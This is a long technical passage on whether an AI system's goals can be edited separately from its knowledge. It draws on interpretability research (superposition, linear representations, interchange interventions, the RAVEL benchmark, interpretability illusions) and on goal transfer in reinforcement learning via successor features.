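The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggest how training would avoid such an arrangement. Five equally common features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it much rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it.

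Elhage and colleagues also studied features that tend to occur together. The networks gave these features perpendicular directions when there was room. In one network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between groups. With less room, the networks put correlated features side by side, and in the tightest cases merged them into one. A merged pair keeps only the combination (a + b)/√2 and loses the difference between *a* and *b*. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when the pairs were active at most 5 per cent of the time, and all of them merged at about 25 to 50 per cent. Features that never occurred together usually ended up pointing in opposite directions.

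None of these features were goals, so any conclusion about goals is an inference. A goal that is active on most inputs occurs together with nearly every fact, which suggests that training would give it little overlap with other features and keep it nearly perpendicular to the facts that matter most. The worry is that a goal could merge with a fact. If a robot favoured caution only on wet floors, a crowded layer might store "wet and cautious" as a single feature, and no edit to that layer could then change one without the other. But in a wide layer, training probably wouldn't merge a goal that affects almost everything the system does.

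If a goal feature stays at 1 throughout training, it always adds 0.1 to the naive reading of the wet floor, and the later layer can remove this error by subtracting 0.1. The network then reads the fact perfectly, so training does not push it toward a readout that ignores the goal. If an engineer later changes the goal to −1, the goal contributes −0.1, the layer still subtracts 0.1, and the reading is off by −0.2. A system that pursues different goals for different users would have encountered such changes in training, which would have favored the corrected readout. This too is an inference from the geometry, but it suggests that a goal could be easier to change cleanly in a system that has had to pursue many.

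Evidence from trained language models is less direct. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines sparse autoencoder features that are active on more than a tenth of inputs, in models including GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. These features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and each pair reconstructs one specific direction. The pairs resemble the way two features share a dimension in the toy networks, but each pair may simply represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. This type of autoencoder needs two features for such a quantity because it can't give a feature a negative value.

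Goals may not stay active, either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to reach a target. Before the model reasoned about its move, its activations carried information about its surroundings and longer-term plans. Afterwards, the activations were more narrowly about the next action. The target's location is as much a fact about the task as a goal, but the result shows that what a layer represents about a goal can change within a single decision.

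### When overlap is useful

Prieto and colleagues found that cross-talk can help a network as well as cause errors. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. The lists used a 10,000-word vocabulary and kept the correlations between words found in real text. The networks gave "December" and "Christmas" overlapping directions, so the presence of one word helped the networks recover the other.

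The clearest example was the word "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct when it appeared alone. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variance, because the band members' surnames added to the reading. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". A ReLU readout with a negative constant suppressed most false alarms when related words appeared without "Beatles".

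Arrangements like this were more common when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does. In these arrangements, related features can overlap by much more than 0.016, a figure that assumes random directions.

If a goal and a fact usually occur together, a network might use the goal as evidence for the fact in the same way. A medical assistant that tries to keep patients alive might read "the patient is in danger" partly from that goal. Changing the goal would weaken the reading, and replacing the readout with one that ignores the goal would discard a useful clue. This is the strongest argument for entanglement from overlapping directions. But the network would still have other evidence about the patient, and retraining could make the readout rely on that instead.

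### Whether features are directions at all

This mathematics assumes that a network represents features along directions. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which every feature has a direction, from a weak version, on which some do. The strong version has known counterexamples, while the weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features without directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

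Plenty of evidence supports the weak version. Linear readouts recover sentiment, the location of places, truthfulness and many other features from language models, and adding the corresponding directions often changes what the models write. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Using a simplified mathematical model, they show that learning to predict the next word by gradually adjusting the weights favours linear representations, in which nearly perpendicular directions represent independent concepts. But Lee and colleagues note that this theory covers only a network's last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

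*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) provides more recent support. It proves that if activation vectors are sums of a few well-separated directions, and the features occur in enough combinations, there is only one efficient way to describe the vectors. Any smaller set of directions would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. The theory predicts that larger sparse autoencoders should keep finding the common features that smaller ones found. In two models that turn text into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features reappeared in all five larger sizes, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is evidence against the view that autoencoders find arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show whether the models use the directions found.

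The counterexamples mostly involve features with more structure than a single number. Language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. If Monday is at the top of the circle and an engineer removes the horizontal direction, Tuesday becomes indistinguishable from Sunday because they are at the same height. Researchers have also found numbers arranged along spirals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, but accepts that single directions approximate some features well. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) proposes a looser picture in which an activation vector is a sum of points from several nearly perpendicular shapes, some straight lines and others curved.

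Curved features make editing harder, but they don't obviously make goals and facts less separable. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to work out the direction from one American city to another, and found that it represented each city's position by two coordinates. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent when they kept only the part of the representation that held the coordinates, and to 22.4 per cent when they removed only that part. The coordinates took up less than a tenth of the dimensions. If a goal occupied a similarly small part of a representation, an engineer could change it by editing several directions together instead of one.

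A search can also fail because researchers have described the feature wrongly. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for telling black pieces from white ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board. Probes for telling "my" pieces from "your" pieces were right 99 per cent of the time. A probe for "wants to help the user" might fail in the same way if the network actually represents "wants to help whoever gave the last instruction".

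A probe can read a feature from a layer even if that feature has no effect on what the network does. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it, and only an intervention can test whether the network uses it. Some goals may also have no corresponding direction. A robot that always favours speed doesn't need to represent that preference while it runs, because its weights can turn facts about the floor directly into fast driving. Its activation vectors might then contain only facts, and an engineer who wanted to change its goal would have to change how later layers respond to those facts.

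## What functional separability means and how it is tested

A robot that always favours speed may have no direction for that goal in its activations, but an engineer might still be able to change what it pursues without damaging what it knows. Functional separability depends on the effects of such changes, so its definition doesn't mention neurons, directions or weights. A system's goal is functionally separable from its knowledge to the extent that some available intervention changes the goal and meets three conditions:

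1. The system acts to bring about the new outcome, including in situations that the engineer never used when designing the intervention.
2. Its factual answers and predictions stay the same.
3. It uses what it already knew to pursue the new goal.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a hospital at night, and an engineer changes its goal from speed to quiet. The robot already knows that the floor of the east corridor creaks. After the change, it should choose quiet ways to work, even in wards where the engineer never tested it. It should still answer correctly when someone asks which corridor creaks. It should also start avoiding the east corridor, although the creaking didn't matter for its old goal.

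A robot could meet the second condition and fail the third by telling a nurse that the east corridor creaks and then driving down it at midnight. It would still have the knowledge, but whatever chooses its routes would not use it. The engineer should test the robot before it practices being quiet, because within a few weeks it might relearn that the corridor creaks.

The second condition also needs an exception for questions about the robot itself. "Which way will you go tonight?" is a factual question, but its answer should change when the goal changes.

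### Changing a belief instead of a goal

The reverse test changes a belief and checks whether the goal stays the same. Suppose the engineer makes the quiet robot believe that the creaking floor is in the west corridor. Its answers about the two corridors should change, along with anything that follows from them, but it should still be trying to be quiet. Its actions will also change, since it will now take the east corridor. The goal counts as unchanged if the actions change in the way you would expect from the old goal and the new belief together.

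This makes it easy to mistake one kind of change for the other. If the east corridor is also the shorter route, a robot whose goal had changed back to speed would take it too. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by asking the robot which corridor creaks, provided it answers honestly, or by watching it in another building, where the goal still matters but the new belief doesn't. A good experiment on separability needs both kinds of evidence.

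Separability comes in degrees because each condition can be partly met. An edit might change the robot's goal in nine situations out of ten, or leave all but a few of its factual answers intact. Separability also depends on which interventions are available. A month of retraining might change a goal without changing what the robot knows, even if no edit to the activations could.

Separability can also hold in only one direction. Suppose a goal and a fact are represented along directions with a cosine of 0.6, and training has corrected the goal's readout for the overlap but not the fact's. Changing the fact then doesn't affect the goal's reading, but moving the goal from +1 to −1 shifts the fact's reading by 1.2. An engineer testing this system could therefore judge it separable or inseparable depending on which of the two they changed first.

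### Why perpendicular directions are not enough

If the directions are perpendicular and the readouts are simple, this problem doesn't arise in the layer itself, but the rest of the network can still make one feature depend on the other.

One way is through normalisation. Transformers usually rescale each activation vector to a standard size before a layer reads it. Suppose a vector contains only the goal *g* and the fact *k*, along perpendicular directions, and the network rescales it to length one. The reading of the fact is then

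k/√(g² + k²)

If the floor is wet (k = 1) and g is 0, the reading is 1. If an engineer raises g to 2, the reading falls to 0.45, and a later layer with a threshold of 0.5 will treat the floor as dry. The effect is much weaker in a realistic layer, where many other features contribute to the length. With 100 other perpendicular features active at a value of 1, the same edit would reduce the reading by about 2 per cent.

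Neurons in later layers can have a larger effect. Suppose a neuron computes k − g and outputs zero if the result is negative. When g is 0, it passes the fact on unchanged. When g is 1, it outputs zero whether the floor is wet or dry, so any layer that relies on this neuron cannot detect a wet floor. A network might well learn something like this if the floor matters only to a cautious robot.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation vector and the other unchanged in every layer examined. In the paper's experiments, perpendicular directions often influenced each other in later layers, but a search that penalised such influence found directions that barely affected each other.

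This standard catches couplings that a single layer's angles would miss, but it isn't quite the right test for functional separability. Taken literally, it would reject the delivery robot's original two-neuron layer. When *g* and *k* are both 1, removing the goal shortens the vector, which raises the cosine for the fact from 0.71 to 1 even though the fact's reading doesn't change. This problem mostly disappears in a wide layer. The standard also measures activations rather than answers, so two directions could pass while the model's knowledge degraded elsewhere.

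The robot has to combine the goal and the fact at some point to decide how fast to drive, so a neuron that depends on both is little evidence of whether one can change without the other.

### Angles that depend on the coordinates

A further problem is that the angle between two directions may be partly an accident of how training wrote the network down. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, *x*, into a vector **λ**(x), and it has a vector **γ**(y) for every word *y* that could come next. The probability of each word is proportional to

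exp(**λ**(x) · **γ**(y))

Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But it can change the angles between the word vectors. Two directions 53 degrees apart could become perpendicular. Training rewards only the predictions, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over another.

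Park and colleagues therefore look for a way of measuring angles that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, since a word can't vary along both independently. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which all causally separable concepts are perpendicular. To estimate one, the researchers assume that a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals nothing about one such concept through the other. For example, learning that the word is French shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man. This leads to the formula

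⟨**u**, **v**⟩ = **u**ᵀ Cov(**γ**)⁻¹ **v**

where Cov(**γ**) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure: rescale the space so that the word vectors vary equally in every direction, and then use the ordinary dot product.

For example, suppose gender is **u** = (1, 0), French is **v** = (0.6, 0.8), and words vary along the two independently and by equal amounts. The ordinary dot product of **u** and **v** is 0.6, but their causal inner product is 0. The formula also gives a steering direction for gender, Cov(**γ**)⁻¹**u** = (1, −0.75). Adding it to the context vector raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and doesn't change the odds of French over English. A later layer's readout can make the same correction for overlap, but Park and colleagues estimate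 it from the vocabulary and don't need to know every other concept's direction.

They tested the method on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. All but one, the relation between a thing and its parts, had a consistent direction, and most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. In one test, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". As the researchers added more of the female direction, "queen" became the most likely word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. The same edit barely changed the odds of "King" over "king", so it changed gender without affecting capitalisation.

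*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it causal selectivity when adding any amount of one concept's direction leaves the probability of a separable concept unchanged. This is close to the second condition of functional separability, but it applies to the choice of the next word, not to knowledge in general.

The angles are weaker evidence than the steering results. According to the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, near-perpendicular concepts of this kind appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Park and colleagues also don't cover the middle layers, where a network would have to combine a goal with what it knows.

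### Swapping one variable at a time

Researchers can test a network's middle layers by borrowing activations from one input and using them on another. This is an interchange intervention. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain it with a tiny network that answers yes only if both of its inputs are true. We can let the inputs be the delivery robot's goal and a fact: *p* is 1 if the robot favours speed, and *q* is 1 if the floor is dry. The robot should drive fast only if both are 1. The network has two neurons:

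neuron 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

neuron 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The robot drives fast if the two outputs add up to more than 1.8. They add up to 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and to at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network always gives the right answer.

If the network keeps track of a goal and a fact separately, we should be able to give a cautious robot on a dry floor the goal of a speedy one and make it drive fast. Suppose we guess that neuron 1 holds the goal. The cautious robot's neurons output −0.34 and 0.94, and the speedy robot's output 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing only neuron 1's output gives 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the robot stays slow, so the guess was wrong. But if we first rotate the activation vector by 20 degrees, its two coordinates become exactly *p* and *q*. Replacing the first coordinate with the speedy robot's and rotating back gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the robot drives fast.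 The goal is therefore separable, but not by replacing the output of a single neuron.

The share of such swaps that have the predicted result is called interchange intervention accuracy. In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, with a variable for each thing it is supposed to track.
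2. Start with some rotation of the activation vector, and assign a few of the rotated coordinates to each variable.
3. Swap one variable's coordinates between two inputs, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining coordinates are for activity that does not affect the behaviour.

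Geiger and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on two tasks, but the results meant different things. In the first, a small network had to determine whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. It had variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" that didn't break down into anything simpler. In the second, a language model had to determine whether one sentence implied another that differed by a single word. The search found a variable that held only the identities of the two differing words, from which the model could later compute whether one implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". The variable had at first seemed to represent that relation itself.

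The same mistake is possible with goals. A search for "wants to help the user" might find a variable that records only who the user is and what they asked for. Swapping its value would change what the system pursues, but by changing its information about the user and the request.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that interchange accuracy relies on the assumption that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks. A low score might mean that the variables share activations, or that the network uses some other algorithm.

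### Can a city change country and keep its language?

The most direct large test of this kind is *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a method can find a feature that controls one attribute of a city, person or object without changing its other attributes. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

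To test a supposed feature for "country", the benchmark runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo and records the feature's value at the last piece of the city's name. It then asks the model which country Paris is in, but replaces the feature's value with the one from Tokyo. If the model answers "Japan", the feature has the intended effect. The benchmark also makes the same replacement while the model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Paris. If the model still answers "French", the replacement has not affected the language.

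The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute to the new value. The Iso score, for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

The researchers tested several methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using attributes that the model already predicted accurately. The table gives each method's overall scores in per cent, first for cities, people and objects that were not in the method's training data, and then for ones that were, but in new prompts.

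| What the edit replaces | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected neurons, trained for isolation too | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Learned subspace (distributed alignment search) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned subspace, trained for isolation too | 60.1 | 65.6 |

By this formula, an edit that did nothing would score about 50, because it would never change the target but would also never disturb anything else. The sparse features therefore did no better than no edit at all. The best method did clearly better, using a subspace with only about 4 per cent of the layer's dimensions, but it was still far from full separation.

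The comparison isn't entirely fair to the weaker methods. The autoencoders learned their features without any signal about which answers should change, while the learned subspaces were trained on that signal. The "neurons" here are single coordinates of the residual stream, and features have little reason to line up with them. Still, sparse features did no better than near-random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' more recent test with Paris and Japan.

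Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. The best method could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its language from its country, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than any one method. Separation also improved with depth. For the country feature, the Iso score rose from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16, so an engineer could get quite different impressions of the same model by editing different layers.

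The hardest pair to separate, a city's country and its language, may be hard because the two facts are related. If Paris were in Japan, its inhabitants might well speak Japanese, so a model that changes both answers may be making a sensible inference, but RAVEL counts this as a failure. Goals and facts usually aren't connected in this way. Learning that a robot now prefers quiet, for example, gives no reason to change one's mind about which corridor creaks. Goals could therefore be easier to separate from facts than some facts are from each other, but RAVEL can't test this because it includes no goals. It also edits only one layer at a time, at the last token of the name, so a low score doesn't rule out a cleaner edit elsewhere.

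### Edits that use an idle pathway

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* with a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third, so only the third neuron carries *x* to the output. The first neuron has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but is always zero.

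Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher wants to make the network behave as if it were 5. Replacing the third neuron's value with its value for input 5 would work. Replacing the part of the activation vector that lies along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the same way also works, even though that direction excludes the third neuron. This edit changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It uses the information about the input in the first neuron to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

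Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence saying that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". To do so, it uses information about which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for this information in one layer's neurons, then replaced its value with the value from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. This removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, on average. But replacing the entire output of the same neurons didn't reduce the preference at all. At least three quarters of the dimensions in these neurons' activations have no effect on anything later in the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the edit reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent.

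A direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect without the part that the researchers had judged idle. Replacing the value of the whole direction removed 140.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, which means that the model usually came to favour the wrong one. The figure was still 127.5 per cent without that part. Subspace edits can therefore find something the network uses, but a successful edit alone doesn't show that they have.

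Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-neuron network, where a change of axes makes the supposedly misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to the GPT-2 case, because the change of axes would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

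The warning matters more for claims about how a network holds its goals than for claims about whether an engineer can change them. If an edit through an idle pathway gave a robot a new goal and met all three conditions, the goal would be separable for the engineer's purposes, but the robot might never have held its old goal along that direction. Because such an edit produces activations that the network doesn't normally have, the engineer would also want to test it in many new situations before relying on it.

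### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the activation vector. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the test becomes uninformative without this restriction, although more flexible maps seem natural if features can be curved. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, there is a map that fits the algorithm to the network. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations and that each layer can be set to produce any possible output.

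This is roughly because the activations still contain all the information about the input. A sufficiently powerful map can compute which input produced them, run the algorithm itself, and produce new activations that make the network give the desired answer. Success on the test then reflects the map's computation rather than the network's.

Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice when they tested models from the Pythia family on the task with the two names, using an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Their flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With rotations, accuracy came close to 100 per cent only in a fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

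If any map between the network and the algorithm is allowed, one could "find" a separate goal variable in almost any network. Given an algorithm with one variable for beliefs and another for the goal, a flexible enough map would make every swap produce the result the algorithm predicts. A claim that a network's goals are separate from its knowledge is therefore meaningful only relative to a restricted set of maps or interventions.

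One solution is to search only for linear maps, though this could miss features that aren't linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that this risk may be modest for language models. At the time, no pretrained large language model was known to use a non-linear representation for a causal variable, although small networks trained on toy tasks did. The other safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

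### Six levels of claim

These experiments support claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and the table illustrates each level with a robot's preference for speed.

| Level | Claim about the preference | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about it | A decoder does better than a guess made without the activations |
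| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers it accurately | A linear probe with a high R² |
| 3. Identification | The direction found is the network's own | A method recovers the true directions from activations alone |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The robot behaves the same after the replacement |
| 5. Causal deployment | It affects behaviour through the claimed pathway | Steering or ablation, with checks on the pathway |
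| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions | Tests that played no part in building the explanation |

A claim can be true at one level and false at a lower one. For example, a direction might steer the robot reliably even if the network itself uses a different one.

Much of the evidence about mixed neurons belongs to the first level, since it shows only that a neuron's output carries some information about both a goal and a fact. Angles between directions are relevant to the second level. RAVEL's replacements provide evidence for the fifth level, and its use of new cities and prompts modestly tests the sixth. In the case of GPT-2's idle pathway, behaviour changed but the claimed pathway was wrong. The flexible maps fitted to random networks show that a perfect score on interventions can be achieved without establishing the sixth level.

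Functional separability doesn't appear in the table because each level concerns a single feature, while separability is a relation between two. To show it, an experiment has to change the goal, as in the fifth level, and also measure how the change affects the system's knowledge and whether the system can use that knowledge to pursue the new goal. The experiment doesn't need the third level, because the definition concerns only the effects of the edit.

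Inseparability is harder to establish than separability. If one edit changes a particular goal without the network losing knowledge, that is enough to show that the two can be separated. If an edit fails, another might still work, so showing inseparability requires explaining why every other available intervention would fail too.

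## How goals and knowledge can be inseparable in function

Every attempt to edit the goal or the fact alone might fail because the system never stored them separately. If it stores only the product of a number for the goal and a number for the fact, nobody can recover both numbers from that product. Reinforcement learning often produces agents like this. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, which are numbers that its designers assign to outcomes, and training adjusts it to collect more reward. A trained agent may pursue something other than reward, but in the small examples below we can treat reward as its goal.

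### Storing answers instead of working them out

A chess program searches through possible moves to see where each would lead, whereas an amortised policy goes straight from a situation to an action. Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* takes the term "amortised" from statistics, where it refers to doing a large computation once so that each later answer takes little computation. With four possible moves at each of ten steps, an agent that checks every sequence must compare about a million, while a trained network needs a single pass. Many systems combine the two methods. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, uses learned estimates to guide its search. People also seem to do both, planning when a task is new and acting on habit when it's familiar.

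Some amortised agents store values instead of actions. The value of taking action *a* in state *s*, written Q*(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E is the average over the possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows.

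An agent can learn these values by starting with guesses and repeatedly replacing each one with an estimate of the right-hand side. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used a neural network to learn such values for video games. The method is model-free, so the agent never builds an explicit estimate of how the game works. It picks the action with the highest value.

### One number for chance and worth

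Suppose an agent at a junction has stored a value of 0.9 for "go left" and 0.3 for "go right", and each leads to a different prize. Going left might give it a 0.9 chance of a prize worth 1, or a 0.45 chance of a prize worth 2.

Now the designers decide that the prize on the left is worth only 0.5. If the chance of getting it is 0.9, going left has a value of 0.45, and the agent should still go left. If the chance is 0.45, the value is 0.225, and the agent should go right. The stored number was 0.9 in both cases, so the agent can't work out from it which way to go. An agent that stored chance and worth separately would only have to change the worth to 0.5 and multiply again.

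An agent that learns a prize's worth has halved can correct its stored value by halving it, but only if the whole value comes from that prize. Suppose the stored value of 0.9 comes partly from apples and partly from pears, and pears become worthless. The new value is 0.6 if apples contributed 0.6 and 0.3 if they contributed 0.3, but the agent has no record of how much they contributed.

More training would eventually give the agent the right values, but it would have to learn the chances again from experience. Functional separability requires the agent to use what it already knew instead.

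Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) ran a test very similar to this example in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They trained agents in environments with two end points, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2, until the agents headed for the first. They then cut the first reward to 1 and had the agents practise while confined to a small zone around that end point, so the agents could discover the new reward without getting new experience of the rest of the environment. An agent that could combine the new reward with its old knowledge would then head for the second end point from almost anywhere outside the zone, but a model-free agent kept heading for the first.

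Having a model of the environment wasn't always enough for an agent to switch to a new goal. One agent with a simple model that predicted one step ahead did switch, because it kept recalculating the values of randomly chosen states. Another had the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so it never revised its values for the rest of the environment. A third agent's model predicted two steps ahead. What happens over two steps depends on what the agent does in between, so the model's predictions reflected the habits the agent had learned for the old goal. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known systems that learn models with neural networks, also adapted poorly.

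However, a failure to adapt doesn't prove that a system's goals and knowledge are inseparable. These systems train on a store of past experience, and after the change the store still contained many examples with the old reward. A smaller store would have lost those examples sooner, but it would also have lost examples from the rest of the environment. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) discarded only old examples that were close to the new ones. Both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted much better with this method.

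### Four combinations

Agents that store values can have inseparable functions without any mixed neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron for the value of going left and another for the value of going right. Each neuron has a single clear meaning, but no edit to these neurons can change the prize's worth while preserving the agent's estimate of its chance, because the network contains no such estimate. All four combinations of neurons and functions are possible:

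| | Separable functions | Inseparable functions |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmixed neurons** | One neuron holds the chance of the prize and another holds its worth | One neuron holds the value of going left and another holds the value of going right |
| **Mixed neurons** | One neuron holds chance plus worth and another holds chance minus worth | One neuron holds the sum of the two actions' values and another holds their difference |

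If the chance is 0.9 and the worth is 1, the neurons in the mixed but separable network output 1.9 and −0.1. As in the delivery robot's layer, a later layer can recover both numbers by adding and subtracting the outputs, but here it must also halve the results. In the mixed and inseparable network, values of 0.9 for left and 0.3 for right give outputs of 1.2 and 0.6. The same arithmetic recovers the two values. A better choice of axes can therefore unmix the neurons in both networks, but it can't split a value into chance and worth.

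A neuron that encodes the value of an action is mixed in the sense that its output depends on both a fact and a goal. The mixing is in the value itself, not in how the neurons represent it. The neuron responds to that one feature, so a search for polysemantic neurons would miss it.

A larger network might also store the chance somewhere else, perhaps because it has learned to answer questions about the prize. Its knowledge would then be intact, but the part that chooses actions wouldn't use it. The hospital robot failed in the same way, since it could say which corridor creaks and still drove down it at midnight.

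### Successor features

An agent can also store part of the calculation. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum:

r = **φ** · **w**

The vector **φ** lists what happened in one step, such as how much food and water the agent found, and **w** lists what each is worth. The value of an action is then

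Q(s, a) = **ψ**(s, a) · **w**

where **ψ**, the action's successor features, lists how much food and water the agent can expect in total, with later amounts discounted, if it takes the action and then follows its usual policy. The worths appear only in **w**, so when a hungry agent becomes thirsty, it can keep **ψ** and change **w**.

Suppose going left has successor features of (0.9, 0), meaning 0.9 units of food and no water, and going right has (0, 0.6). If food and water are each worth 1 per unit, the values are 0.9 and 0.6, and the agent goes left. If the worth of food drops to 0.5, the values become 0.45 and 0.6, and the agent goes right without any new experience.

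The separation is incomplete, because **ψ** describes what happens under the old policy, not what the agent could do under a different one. Suppose the left turn leads to a second fork, with food one way and water the other. An agent that learned its successor features while hungry always took the branch with the food, so it has recorded no water on the left. When it becomes thirsty, it will turn right for 0.6 units of water, even if there are two units on the left.

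Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) give a counterexample of the same kind in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, and measure how much the method helps. In a grid of 100 cells where the goal moved from corner to corner, agents with successor features took 34.5 steps on average to reach it, compared with 99.5 for agents that stored ordinary values. This advantage depended on exploring widely again each time the goal moved. When the agents explored at a constant moderate rate, they learned the route to the first goal but ran out of time on the next one.

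One of the two main ways to reduce the dependence on an old policy is to keep successor features for several policies, as Barreto and colleagues do, and choose the action with the highest value under any of them. If the stored values are exact, the agent does at least as well on the new goal as any of its old policies would. For example, an agent that had once been thirsty would still have a policy that takes the branch with the water.

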